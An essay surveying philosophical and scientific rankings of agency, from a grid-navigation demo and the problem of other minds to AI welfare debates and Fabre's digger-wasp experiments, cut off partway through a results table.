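# Levels of agency, and whether behaving like a higher agent means thinking like one

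## Agency, behaviour and cognition

An agent is something that can act, and agency is the exercise of that ability. This definition, which is close to the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, covers people and cats, and on some accounts bacteria and computer programs too. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have therefore ranked agents by the capacities that produce their behaviour, from purely reactive systems up to people who weigh reasons. An agent's level of agency is its place in such a ranking. Applying these rankings takes care because observers see only the behaviour and have to infer the capacities, and quite different capacities can produce the same behaviour.

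In the interactive web page *Levels of Agency Demo* (2024), three programs, A, B and C, each control a marker on a grid that contains food. At every step, each program receives the positions of its marker and the food, and returns up, down, left or right. When the reader presses start, all three markers travel to the food, and the reader cannot tell them apart by their movements.

The reader can then move the food. A keeps going right and misses it, because A's code is only an instruction to go right, and the food happened to be in that direction before. B and C both change course, and they match each other wherever the reader puts the food, until the reader draws a wall across the path. B then heads for the food regardless of the wall, while C goes around it because C plans its route.

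Behaviour here means anything a system does that an observer could record, including how long it takes. Cognition is the inner processing that leads to behaviour, such as remembering, inferring or planning. A capacity is an ability to do something in the right circumstances, and a system can have one for a long time without those circumstances arising. C, for example, could get round walls before there were any walls. People have many such unused abilities. In *Cohabitation*, Stevan Harnad recalls how the psychologist D. O. Hebb would present two numbers to a class, say 7 and 2, and remind the students how differently they would respond if someone had told them earlier, perhaps much earlier, to subtract or to multiply. Until the numbers appear, a student told to subtract may look exactly like one told to multiply.

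The demo's author doubts that program A is an agent at all. But the standard textbook of artificial intelligence, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, treats an agent as a system that receives percepts and performs actions, and describes each agent by a function from sequences of percepts to actions. "Always go right" is such a function. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), objects that the textbook assumes the agency of artificial systems without defending it. Philosophers of action usually start from a contrast between what someone does, such as a deliberate kick, and what merely happens to them, such as the kick that follows a doctor's tap below the knee. Wong argues that this contrast already assumes the system can act, which is what needs to be shown for a new kind of system.

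Program A's behaviour suggested more than was there, but behaviour can also suggest less. In *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998), Zenon Pylyshyn imagines a sealed box that sends English words in Morse code as electrical pulses along wires. Over a long period, observers find that a double pulse comes before a single one, except after a certain longer pattern, when the order flips. The single pulse stands for *e*, the double pulse for *i* and the longer pattern for *c*, so the observers have rediscovered the spelling rule "i before e except after c". A programmer could easily write a model that reproduces this regularity, but the model would reveal almost nothing about how the box works. If the box were given German to send, the rule would disappear from its output with no change to the wiring, because the box can send any string of letters.

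### Equivalence in the situations tested, and in all possible ones

Two systems are behaviourally equivalent when they give the same responses in the same situations, so equivalence depends on which situations are compared. Programs A, B and C are equivalent in the demo's first arena, and B and C are equivalent in the arenas without walls. No two of the programs are equivalent across all the arenas a reader could draw.

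Testing alone can rarely establish the unrestricted kind of agreement. There are 9,900 ways to place a program and its food on different cells of a ten-by-ten grid, and a computer could test them all in moments. If each of the other 98 cells can either hold a piece of wall or stay empty, the number of arenas rises above 10³³, and testing them at a billion per second would take around 10¹⁷ years. Someone who says that two such programs would agree in every arena is therefore relying on something besides the tests, perhaps a reading of the code or a generalisation from the sample.

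Conversation leaves even more cases untested. Dawson (2013), in *Mind Body World*, describes a 1972 trial of PARRY, a program that simulated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia and updated values for fear, anger and mistrust as it talked. Forty practising psychiatrists read transcripts of teletype interviews, some with PARRY and some with human patients, and did no better than chance at telling them apart. This does not establish behavioural equivalence even within those transcripts, since a reader may fail to distinguish two patients whose answers differ. It also does not show what PARRY would have typed if an interviewer had strayed from the subject.

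Adding more tests of the same kind may not help much. In an arena without walls, a thousand new positions for the food would reveal nothing more about B and C, but one wall in the right place would distinguish them. A discriminating test is one for which rival accounts of the inner process predict different results, and it can distinguish only between accounts someone has thought of. The wall rules out the hypothesis that C heads straight for the food, but not the possibility that C is a program with a stored detour for that particular wall.

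### Three grades of cognitive equivalence

Even if two systems responded identically in every possible situation, they might arrive at their responses in different ways. They are cognitively equivalent only to the extent that they produce their behaviour in the same way.

The lowest grade requires only that the two systems compute the same function, meaning that they pair the same inputs with the same outputs. Cognitive scientists call this weak equivalence, and it is little more than behavioural equivalence across all possible inputs. Dawson notes that infinitely many algorithms can compute any given function, so two weakly equivalent systems can produce all the same outputs without sharing any working parts. For example, program B in the wall-free grid could be replaced with a table of 9,900 entries that lists a move for each pair of positions. The marker would travel exactly as before,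 but each move would be looked up in the table, whereas B compares the two positions to work out a direction.

A stricter grade is what Pylyshyn calls strong equivalence. Two systems are strongly equivalent if they compute the same function by the same algorithm on the same architecture, meaning the same basic operations and the same ways of storing and retrieving information. In his example, a computer and a schoolchild can get the same answers in arithmetic, but the computer works in binary, with operations that nobody teaches at school, so it fails as a model of the child's thinking.

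These grades correspond to levels in a scheme that the vision scientist David Marr set out in 1982. He described an information-processing system at a computational level (what function it computes), an algorithmic level (by what steps) and an implementational level (in what physical material). In *Marr's Three Levels*, McClamrock (1991) pairs these with the levels that Pylyshyn calls semantic, syntactic and physical, but argues that the threefold division is partly misleading. Weak equivalence is a match at the computational level, and strong equivalence extends the match to the algorithm. Neither requires the same materials, just as a logic gate can be made from water pipes, electronics or neurons. Architecture fits the scheme a little awkwardly because it falls between algorithm and hardware. For example, the size of a calculator's number store affects its rounding errors, but two calculators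 with different electronics may have stores of the same size.

When two systems give the same answers, timing them can often reveal whether they use different procedures, without any need to look inside. In an experiment that Saul Sternberg published in 1966, people memorised a few letters, then saw a single letter and pressed one button if it belonged to the set and another if it did not. Many procedures would give the right answers. If people check the letters one at a time and stop when they find a match, each extra letter in the set should add about twice as much time to a "no" as to a "yes", because a "no" requires checking the whole list and a "yes" only half of it on average. Sternberg found that each extra letter added a constant amount of time, and the same amount for both answers. This suggests that people go through the entire list even after they have found the letter, which is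 not at all how it feels to them. Pylyshyn concedes that the full facts are more complicated and that disagreements persist, and the inference assumes that more steps take more time. Still, the experiment shows that right and wrong answers are only part of the behavioural evidence, and that further measurements such as response times can bear on which procedure is used.

The highest grade requires the same mental states: the same beliefs and desires and, if there is anything it feels like to be the system, the same experience. Whether the lower grades already guarantee this depends on what a mental state is. Behaviourism in psychology explains what an organism does by its inputs, its outputs and its history of reward and punishment; the philosophical version holds that having a mental state just is being disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalism holds that a state's causal role makes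 it the kind of mental state it is, regardless of what the system is made of. That role consists of what causes the state, how it interacts with other inner states and what behaviour it leads to.

Philosophical behaviourists hold that two systems have the same mental states if they would behave alike in all possible situations. The philosopher Ned Block argued against this claim by imagining a machine that converses from stored replies. Functionalists require the two systems to share the same inner organisation as well. Someone who thinks that experience is a further fact beyond organisation could accept that a system matches another in both respects and still ask whether it feels anything.

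### The problem of other minds

An older form of that question is about other people. People usually know their own pain or anger directly, but know someone else's only through what that person says and does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* distinguishes everyday doubt, such as whether someone is really angry, from the radical doubt that everyone else might be an automaton that moves and talks as people do without thinking or feeling. A. J. Ayer pointed out that telepathy would not help, because if one person came to have another's experience, it would then be the first person's own.

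John Stuart Mill gave the classic answer in 1865. He argued that we infer other people's feelings by analogy with ourselves. We know from our own case that a body like ours is a precondition of feelings, and that feelings cause acts and "outward signs". We observe similar bodies and behaviour in other people, so we infer that feelings link the two in them as well.

The standard objection to inferring other minds from one's own is that it generalises from one case. Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, compares this to owning a purple bow tie, which is no reason to think that other people own one. Ayer's reply to the objection was that each person has observed the link between feeling and behaviour many times. This does not help much, because all those observations come from the same person and may not hold for anyone else.

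Alec Hyslop defends the analogy differently. He concedes that we can't infer like causes from like effects. The three programs on the grid show why, since they move identically in the first arena from different causes. But he argues that like causes do have like effects, so if the physical states of one person's body cause that person's mental states, similar physical states in someone else should cause similar mental states. The argument now depends on the similarity of the bodies, and a single well-understood case may be enough to establish the causal link. Among other objections, Don Locke complained that nobody could check the conclusion, even in principle, and Norman Malcolm, following Wittgenstein, denied that anyone learns what pain is from their own case.

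Many philosophers have since preferred to argue from the best explanation. On this view, which Robert Pargetter defended in 1984, we believe in other minds for the same sort of reason that physicists believe in electrons, which nobody observes but which explain what we do observe better than any available alternative. Pargetter's rival hypotheses are that God controls other people's behaviour, that one is unique in having mental states that cause one's behaviour, and that others have mental states of an entirely different nature. None is very plausible. The argument can also extend to creatures whose behaviour is unlike ours. Andrew Melnyk has replied that outward behaviour is too little evidence by itself, and that the explanation relies on what each of us knows at first hand. The argument is also weaker where rival explanations are more plausible, as they may be for a computer program or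 an insect.

Some philosophers deny that we infer other people's mental states from their behaviour. John McDowell holds that we can literally perceive that someone is in pain, in their face or conduct. Fred Dretske makes a more modest claim: Sally can see that Tom is angry, without seeing the anger itself, as long as Tom would not look angry to her unless he was. This condition is often met between people who know each other well, but we would need to find out whether it is met for an unfamiliar kind of system.

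What shared origins add is the subject of Sober's paper. Suppose that Self and Other both show some behaviour, that in Self a mental state M produces it, and that in Other the producer could be either M or some alternative mechanism A. Suppose too that the two inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor, and that a more remote ancestor lacked it. If both have M, then M need have evolved only once. If Self has M and Other has A, evolution must have made at least two changes. The first hypothesis is more economical, and Sober shows that, where certain conditions hold, it also makes the evidence more probable:

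Pr(Self has M | Other has M) > Pr(Self has M | Other has A)

The bar means "given that". The conditions are that having M in an ancestor raises the chance of M in its descendants, that no outcome is certain or impossible, and that lineages evolve independently after they split. By Bayes's rule, learning that Self has M multiplies the odds that Other has M rather than A by the left-hand side divided by the right. The argument shows only that this ratio is greater than one. It could be 1.1 or 50, and Sober gives no figure, though the ratio should usually be larger for close relatives than for distant ones.

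Even a single case, such as one's own mind, can be informative about other minds if they have common causes, just as one ball from one urn can be informative about another urn if someone filled both from the same stock. The sceptic who says that one's own mind is no guide to anyone else's is asserting, without evidence, that there are no such common causes. Two human beings share ancestors, a developmental process and very similar nervous systems. Parents and teachers can also be common causes, since they pass on ways of responding that have nothing to do with genes.

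The support weakens as these links disappear. M and A are equally parsimonious if Self and Other evolved the behaviour separately, or if Other uses different neural machinery. Different machinery does not show that Other lacks M, but it removes this reason for attributing M to Other. Extraterrestrials would share no ancestors with us, and neither do computers, which people have designed to produce certain behaviours. Sober concludes that extrapolation from one's own case fails for extraterrestrials and arguably for computers. An investigator can still attribute mental states to such a system, but only as an outside observer. Wong describes two ways to do this. The investigator can work like a field biologist who meets a new species and can only watch and interact with it, or like a physiologist who studies the mechanisms inside.

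## How agency has been ranked

Ranking systems by agency requires a set of levels and a criterion for moving a system up a level. Philosophers and scientists have chosen very different criteria, such as how a system finds out which actions work, which mental states it has, and whether its rules change with use. A system can therefore rank high by one criterion and low by another.

### Trial and error, and control

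The philosopher Daniel Dennett ranked creatures by how they use trial and error. As Godfrey-Smith (2018) explains in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, the creatures in Dennett's "Tower of Generate and Test" all produce variations and keep the ones that work, but they differ in where the testing happens.

Darwinian creatures adapt only by genetic mutation and natural selection. A tendency to walk onto thin ice dies out among them because the animals that have it drown. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, also learn by trial and error during their own lives, so one that falls through the ice and gets out will avoid it next time. Popperian creatures can try out an action internally and foresee the fall. As the philosopher Karl Popper put it, our theories can then "die in our stead". Gregorian creatures use social tools, especially language, to benefit from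 what others have found out, so they can read a sign warning of thin ice.

In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) calls all four kinds caricatures and accepts that there are creatures in between. Rats, for example, can learn from a single bout of sickness to avoid a smell that came before it. Dennett thinks the smell simply provokes an aversive reaction, even though the rat seems to be consulting an updated model of the world, as a Popperian creature would. He considers the reaction a simple substitute for a model, and thinks the rat is easy to trick because it relies on the smell so mindlessly.

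Godfrey-Smith complains that Dennett has sometimes required much less than this of a Popperian creature. Dennett has counted fish as Popperian because they use information from their surroundings to filter new behaviours instead of trying them out blindly. Classical conditioning already provides such a filter. It teaches an animal that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food. Godfrey-Smith argues that a Popperian creature must also assess the consequences of an action it has not yet performed. People can do this, and perhaps some other mammals and some birds can too.

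The psychologist Michael Tomasello, in *The Evolution of Agency*, ranks agents by how they control their behaviour. His model is the feedback control system, which has a goal, senses the current situation, compares the two, acts to reduce the difference and then senses the result. A lizard works this way if it corrects its course whenever the insect it is chasing moves. Tomasello's agents move up by adding further tiers of control on top of this loop:

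- Goal-directed agents, which he traces to early vertebrates, have only the basic loop. They pursue goals flexibly and decide what to do as the situation changes.
- Intentional agents, which appeared with early mammals, have an executive tier as well. They simulate possible actions and their outcomes before choosing, and can hold back an action that they have started to prepare.
- Rational agents, which appeared with early apes, have a second executive tier that monitors the decision-making itself. Such an agent can notice that it lacks some information and go to look for it. It also understands the causes of events and the intentions behind actions.
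- Socially normative agents, which appeared with early humans, form joint goals with others and regulate their own behaviour by the standards of the partnership or group.

Tomasello uses living species as stand-ins for these ancestors. According to emptywheel's *Free Will Agency and Evolution* (2023), a blog series on the book, the stand-ins include lizards, squirrels and great apes, while the nematode worm *C. elegans* represents animals with no agency. The worm has only 302 neurons, but Godfrey-Smith notes that it can undergo classical conditioning. It can therefore adapt within its lifetime, which a merely Darwinian creature cannot, yet it falls below the lowest level in Tomasello's ranking.

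### Beliefs, desires and reasons

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) ranks agents by their mental states. It sets aside broader senses of agency, in which a thermostat is an agent because it senses and responds, or a simple program is one because it learns to win at noughts and crosses. Its lowest level is intentional agency, the capacity to pursue goals by way of beliefs, desires and intentions. These states represent what is the case, what ought to be the case and what to do, and they work together to turn perception into action.

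Reflective agency adds the ability to form attitudes about one's own attitudes, and to endorse or reject them. Rational agency adds the ability to consider whether those attitudes are justified, and to adopt principles as rules of conduct. Someone who wants another drink, believes there is one in the fridge and goes to get it acts as an intentional agent. If they also wish they did not want it, they are exercising reflective agency. If they then decide that a hard day is a poor reason for drinking, and resolve to stop at two in future, they are exercising rational agency.

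These capacities vary in form and degree. Typical adult humans have thoughts that can be true or false and can be logically related to one another, which makes all three kinds of agency more powerful. Long and colleagues say that other animals appear to lack such thoughts, but that many have a limited capacity for symbolic thought, planning and representing their own mental states.

Jeff Sebo, one of the report's two lead authors, presented a revised scheme with three levels in May 2026 at a symposium held by IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a report on the symposium, describes his scheme. Minimal agency involves goal-directed behaviour, interaction with the environment and adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency adds the ability to reflect on and assess oneself, and to change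 what one believes or wants when there is good reason to, so it includes the reflective level that was separate in 2024.

This report uses Sebo's three levels to assess the cases that follow, from the digger wasp to language models. The levels apply to both animals and machines. They also distinguish pursuing a goal from having a belief or desire about it, and most of the disputes are about that distinction.

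Writers use the same terms differently. Tomasello counts great apes as rational agents, whereas Sebo associates rational agency most closely with adult humans. Tomasello's goal-directed agents need only a feedback loop, but psychologists who test rats for goal-directed action require that the animal exp
 a certain outcome and currently want it.

Some participants at the symposium doubted that human agency should be the benchmark. They suggested that accounts centred on self-awareness and autonomy may reflect one culture's idea of a person, and that other forms of agency deserve study on their own terms. Their warning applies to any scale with adult humans at the top, because such a scale measures how closely a system resembles us and may miss what it does differently. Sebo advised asking which capacities matter for the question at hand instead of whether a system is "really" an agent.

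### Three classes of information processing

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how they transform their inputs, without using mental vocabulary. In its formulas, I is the input, R is the output, t is time and ε is random error that averages zero.

Class I: R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t)

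Class II: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

Class III: Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, where Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

A Class I system has no memory and only multiplies its input by a factor α. This factor may drift over time but never depends on the input, so anyone who knows α can recover the input from the output, apart from the noise. An ordinary resistor is an example, since the current through it is proportional to the voltage.

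A Class II system applies a fixed transformation T, which may filter the input or reduce it to a yes or no, so the original can no longer be recovered. It can also have an internal state that carries traces of earlier inputs. The standard example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has previously received.

After each output of a Class III system, the rule G replaces the current transformation T with a new one that depends on what the system has just done. Examples include models of biological neural networks and artificial recurrent networks.

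Kagan and colleagues simulated one device of each class, fed all three a smoothly oscillating input and plotted output against input. The Class I device, which they call a thermostat, produced two fixed lines. The memristor produced a loop because the same voltage gave different currents depending on what had come before. It retraced this loop in every cycle. The third device was a memristor that adjusted its own sensitivity to its recent activity, and its loop gradually shifted and changed shape.

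They propose that genuine agency arises only in Class III systems, but they do not claim that every Class III system is an agent. The self-adjusting memristor, for example, is a Class III system that few people would call an agent.

Kagan and colleagues give "classical on/off thermostats" as an example of Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" as an example of the higher Class II. Bang-bang control means switching something fully on or fully off, so the names do not explain the difference.

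Class I is troublesome because it requires both that a system has no memory and that its input can be recovered from its output. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it meets the first condition, because its output depends only on the present temperature. But it fails the second, because it gives the same output at 10 degrees as at 15, so nobody could work out the temperature from the output. Many household thermostats fail both, because they switch on at, say, 19 degrees and off at 21. At 20 degrees, whether the heating is on depends on whether the room has been warming up or cooling down.

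The simulated thermostat fits the Class I formula only because a regular clock signal, unconnected to the input, controls its switching, which makes it more like a heater on a timer. On a strict reading of the formulas, any thermostat that responds to temperature belongs in Class II. This does not affect the claim that agency requires Class III, since no ordinary thermostat reaches that class.

The upper boundary is also less clear than it looks. Because the rule G never changes, one could treat T as part of the system's internal state. The whole system would then follow a single fixed rule with a larger memory, which would make it Class II. Kagan and colleagues describe the plain memristor in much this way. Its resistance changes with use, but they count the resistance as depending on a state and the law as fixed. Whether a system's rules change or only its state may therefore depend on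 how one separates the two.

### Towers, trees and profiles

Two rankings can place the same two systems in opposite orders. Program C planned a route around the wall in the grid demo, but if its code never changes, it falls short of Class III however well it plans. The self-adjusting memristor reaches Class III without planning. In Dennett's tower, by contrast, creatures that plan rank above creatures that only adjust to experience.

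A single ranking of agents would make sense if every agent with a higher capacity also had the lower ones. Godfrey-Smith asks whether this is true of animals. Evolution branches, but capacities can still form a tower if one always appears before another and every organism with the later one also has the earlier one. He adds a level to Dennett's tower, between the Darwinian and the Skinnerian, for "Humean" creatures capable of classical conditioning.

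The evidence supports the lower part of the tower fairly well. Godfrey-Smith relies on a 2013 review by Clint Perry and two colleagues, which lists the kinds of learning that experimenters have found in different invertebrates. Bees, crabs and crickets are capable of instrumental learning, in which an animal learns from the good or bad consequences of its own actions. Spiders and wasps are capable of classical conditioning, but the review found no reports of instrumental learning in either. If the review is right, all Skinnerian creatures are Humean, but some Humean creatures are not Skinnerian. Godfrey-Smith treats the gaps with caution, since experimenters may have used the wrong stimuli, and negative results are harder to publish.

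Some specialists doubt that learning divides into two kinds that can be ranked. If a rat presses a lever, gets food and then presses more often, one could say that it has learned from the consequences of its action, or that it has learned that the experience of pressing predicts food, just as a bell might. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs argues that most situations in which animals learn associations fit either description or involve both processes. Some animals are also borderline cases, such as nematodes, which avoid food that has made them sick, and sea anemones, which become less bold after losing a fight.

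Godfrey-Smith replies that classical conditioning and instrumental learning are still distinct in principle. An animal that could not tell good outcomes from bad ones might still learn that one event follows another, and respond to the first as if the second were coming. But if it had only classical conditioning, learning that a lever press predicts food would give it no reason to press the lever. It could only expect food once the lever went down. The minimal mechanisms also differ. Classical conditioning needs only a connection that strengthens when two neurons fire together, whereas instrumental learning needs some way for the results of an action to affect whether the animal repeats it. This seems right for the simplest possible cases, but it does not help an experimenter whose animal may be doing both.

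Above the Skinnerian level, Godfrey-Smith thinks the tower turns into a network. Several capacities build on instrumental learning, and an animal may have some without the others:

- Abstraction. Bees that have learned to choose the larger of two objects can apply the rule to a new pair, even when the smaller of the new objects is more like the one they chose in training.
- Causal reasoning. An animal that sees the wind shake fruit from a branch may realise that it could shake the branch itself.
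- Mapping. Honeybees find their way home after disruptions that should defeat simpler methods of navigation.
- Imitation. Tortoises and stingrays, which are not notably social, can copy others.

Bees may be able to abstract, map and imitate without a rich notion of cause, and octopuses may imitate and map without much use for abstraction. It would be hard to rank one above the other. Imitation is also a problem for the top of Dennett's tower, which places social tools above internal testing. Animals that probably can't test actions internally, and so aren't Popperian, can still benefit from what others have learned by copying them.

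The fruit example also shows that different capacities can produce the same behaviour. A Skinnerian creature might shake a branch at random, get fruit and keep shaking branches. Once it has learned this, it may behave just as the causal reasoner does. Alex Taylor and colleagues designed a puzzle box test to tell the two apart. An animal that understood causes should have been able to work out, from how the box operated, actions it had never performed. Two-year-old children found these new actions and New Caledonian crows did not, though the crows repeated actions that had earned them food.

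In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) replace the single scale with seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees. They treat an agent as a point in a space with one dimension per capacity, so an agent has a profile instead of a rank. Their two examples of low profiles are the larva of a sponge and a robot vacuum cleaner. They do not score either one, but their descriptions suggest roughly the following profiles.

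| Capacity | What it involves | Sponge larva | Robot vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Detecting and representing the surroundings, one's own state and the available behaviours | Detects light and immediate threats | Has a map of the room and detects dust |
| Goal-directedness | Having goals or values and directing resources at them | Seeks a place to anchor on a reef | Cleans the floor |
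| Expectation | Assigning expected values to behaviours | None described | None described |
| Decision-making | Selecting and starting a behaviour | Swims towards light, dodges threats | Turns itself on or off as dust levels change |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time | Incapable of planning | Makes periodic checks, but no planning described |
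| Learning | Revising expectations that turn out wrong | None described | Learns its map by wandering at random |
| Autonomy | Doing all this without outside control | Acts on its own | Runs without anyone steering it |

Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as people remember how limited the profile is. They contrast the larva with a grain of sand in a current, which might follow a similar path through the water. Only the larva uses what it senses and its own resources to accomplish something.

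A profile holds more information than a rank, but it does not always show which of two agents has more agency. The dimensions are also not fully independent. Expectation, for example, combines representation with goals, so anything that has expectation must have some of both. The profile therefore keeps some of the ladder's order.

Sebo's three levels avoid most of these objections because each includes the one below it by definition. A rational agent is an intentional agent with further abilities, whatever order those abilities evolved in. But the levels are coarse, so a bee and an octopus might both count as minimal agents, or both as intentional ones, despite achieving that agency in different ways.

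### Which levels depend on behaviour and which on inner process

Minimal agency depends almost entirely on what a system does. A system that pursues goals and adapts to its surroundings across the relevant range of situations is a minimal agent, however it works internally. An observer who has seen only a few situations can be misled, as program A's first run showed, but can correct the mistake by watching more behaviour, without examining the system's internals.

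The Popperian level is different because it depends on an inner process. An animal that stays off thin ice may have foreseen the fall, fallen through before, or inherited a dislike of ice. It could behave the same way in all three cases, but it would be acting as a Popperian creature only in the first. The Darwinian and Gregorian levels depend partly on history, since they concern whether a behaviour came from natural selection or from other people. Skinnerian learning is a mixed case because it is identified by a lasting change in behaviour, but the dispute over lever-pressing is about what causes that change.

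Tomasello defines all his levels by how control is organised inside the agent, though his main evidence is flexible behaviour in new circumstances. Sebo's intentional and rational agency require beliefs, desires and the ability to reflect on them. A system can behave like an agent at levels such as these without being one. Interpretationists would deny this of intentional agency, because they think that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways best predicted by ascribing them. On their view, a system that behaved in every possible situation like something with beliefs would have beliefs.

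Kagan and colleagues take an intermediate position. They object to inferring agency from outward behaviour, partly because circumstances can hide a capacity, as the best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards. They therefore define their classes by how a system processes information. But they distinguished their three devices by the loops in plots of output against input, so a long enough record of behaviour could tell the devices apart. Such a record can show that a system has memory or adapts without showing what mechanism is responsible.

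Researchers also disagree about what to assume before they have evidence about the inner process. The primatologist Frans de Waal wrote in 1991 that if chimpanzees' social behaviour resembles ours, the simplest assumption is that the underlying psychology does too. Sober's argument from common ancestry gives this some support. Dennett accepts that de Waal's assumption is the simplest, but recommends starting instead from the hypothesis that animal minds, including those of chimpanzees, are profoundly different from ours, because living things very often do clever things without understanding what they are doing. Either starting point can be useful, but it only determines who has to produce the evidence.

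### Agency as a ground of moral status

A system's level of agency may also affect how others ought to treat it. Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, and it is a welfare subject if things can go better or worse for it. Sentientism, as van der Deijl (2025) describes it, holds that sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is both necessary and sufficient for moral status. The rival view is that agency is also a ground of moral status, or even the only one.

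Long and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that agency suffices without consciousness. They begin with the plausible idea that a life goes better when its owner's desires come true, even if the owner never notices. Suppose a writer wants above all to have a novel published, and after the writer's death a relative burns the manuscript. Some philosophers would say that this harms the writer, who experiences nothing. If unfelt frustration can harm a person, perhaps it can also harm an intentional agent that has never felt anything.

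The higher levels of agency add further grounds for moral status. Reflective agents can have desires about their own desires and about how they relate to others. Rational agents that can communicate can make agreements with one another, and in Kant's ethics, rational beings are owed respect because they are rational. Long and colleagues note that some contemporary Kantians, such as Christine Korsgaard, base moral status on sentience instead. Delon, in *Agential value*, argues that agency is sufficient for welfare and moral status, independent of sentience.

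Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply this kind of reasoning to existing programs built around language models. They argue that such programs can have wellbeing on two of the main theories of it, one based on satisfied desires and the other on a list of goods such as knowledge. They do not claim to have proved this, but they think the uncertainty is enough to change how we should treat these systems. Fanciullo (2025), in *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?*, replies that the leading versions of these theories do not imply that current systems can have wellbeing. This objection leaves open whether a more advanced agent could have welfare without sentience.

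Veit (2026), in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies more generally that only sentient beings can be welfare subjects. Veit grants, for the sake of argument, that a system without consciousness could have desires and knowledge, and that such things can benefit someone who does not feel the benefit. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also rely on the principle that an individual is a welfare subject if and only if it can possess at least one of the goods that make up welfare, and Veit thinks this principle needs an argument. Health may be such a good, and a plant can be healthy, but it does not follow that plants have welfare. The example is less effective against a theory based on desires, since plants presumably have none.

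To defend their view, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a being that is physically identical to a human but experiences nothing. They then give it a single unchanging experience of a white visual field, or of mild pleasure. It seems odd that this addition should make its satisfied desires count, so they infer that consciousness is not what the being lacked. Veit answers that on many views such a being is impossible, because anything with the full organisation of a human would be conscious. Even if it is possible, the added pleasure has nothing to do with the being's desires. Veit thinks we would judge the being better off if it felt satisfaction on getting what it wanted.

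Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also disagree with Veit about sleep. A person's desires can come true while they are unconscious, and this seems to benefit them, so a defender of the sentience requirement has to say that the capacity for consciousness is enough. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that something could then be a welfare subject without ever having an experience. Veit accepts this, saying that if scientists duplicated a human being, kept the duplicate frozen and destroyed it five years later, it would have been a welfare subject with a welfare level of zero. Veit adds that a desire matters to someone's welfare only if they have experienced it at least once. Desires that come true during sleep or after death could then still count, but a system that has never experienced anything would be excluded. Someone who thinks that the unfelt satisfaction of a desire is good in itself may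 wonder why it matters so much whether the desire was ever felt.

Part of the dispute depends on what beliefs and desires are. On one view, a state is a desire if it plays the right role in guiding action, so an agent could have desires without being conscious. On another, which Long and colleagues mention, a state is a desire only if it feels like something to have it. Intentional agency would then require consciousness, so it could not be a basis for moral status in agents that aren't conscious.

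Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, think people have to decide how to act before anyone settles these questions. They regard Veit's position as a serious alternative that they do not need to refute, and recommend precautions in proportion to the evidence that a system has interests and to the harm it might suffer. Evidence about inner processes would matter a great deal to such a policy. It would matter much less to ethical behaviourists, who think that behaving like a being with moral status is reason enough to be treated as one.

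## The digger wasp and its burrow

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* stocks her burrow with insects such as crickets. Her sting paralyses a cricket without killing it, so it stays fresh for the grub that will eat it. She drags the cricket home by its antennae, leaves it at the entrance and goes down alone. A few seconds later she comes back up, takes hold of the cricket and pulls it in. She lays an egg on it and eventually seals the burrow.

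This behavior looks like foresight. The wasp provides food for a grub that has not hatched, and her trip underground looks like a check that the burrow is clear before she drags in a cricket several times her own weight. A person who did the same would look first because they wanted to store the cricket and believed that something might be in the way. If the wasp also acts on such wants and beliefs, she is an intentional agent.

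### Fabre's forty repetitions

The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre interrupted the routine in experiments he published in 1879. While a wasp was underground, he moved her cricket a few inches from the entrance. She came up, fetched the cricket back to the entrance and went down again alone, although she had only just been inside. Fabre moved the cricket forty times with one wasp, and she did the same thing each time.

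In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traces how this experiment became famous in cognitive science. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, retold it in a 1963 book on the brain without mentioning Fabre. The wasp's behaviour reminded him of computer subroutines, which run whenever the input meets certain conditions. Douglas Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge's version in *Scientific American* in 1982 and, according to the language site World Wide Words, coined the word "sphexish" for this kind of unthinking, pre-programmed behaviour. He later applied the word to people, suggesting that any artist with an individual style is sphexish to that extent.

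Dennett had already quoted the passage in 1973 as an example of a mechanistic explanation. In *Elbow Room* (1984), he used it to describe a common fear about free will, which is that we may be sphexish too, only less obviously. Fabre, by contrast, believed that God had created each species along with its behaviour, and thought the wasp's failure showed how far instinct is from reason. Keijzer points out that people have used the same story to support both the view that the human mind is fundamentally different from an insect's and the view that it is a more complicated mechanism of the same sort.

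### The results that the story left out

Wooldridge probably took the story from *The Science of Life* (1931), by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, which his book lists as a reference. He left out a second experiment, which Keijzer found later in that book's paragraph about Fabre's forty trials. In that experiment, an American *Sphex* eventually dragged her prey straight in.

Fabre had seen the same thing in another colony of the same species. The first wasp he tested took her cricket straight down into the burrow after two or three trials, and her neighbours did too, some sooner and some later. The next day, at a third site, the wasps repeated the routine every time. Fabre decided that the wasps that stopped repeating it were a minority, though Keijzer notes that he gave no reason for treating endless repetition as the normal case.

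The American experiment was by George and Elizabeth Peckham, who admired Fabre's work but were Darwinians and saw variation in nearly everything wasps did. Several later researchers repeated the test, some of them with wasps that hunt caterpillars:

| Investigator | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Yellow-winged *Sphex*, two colonies | Repeated the visit every time, in one case forty times |
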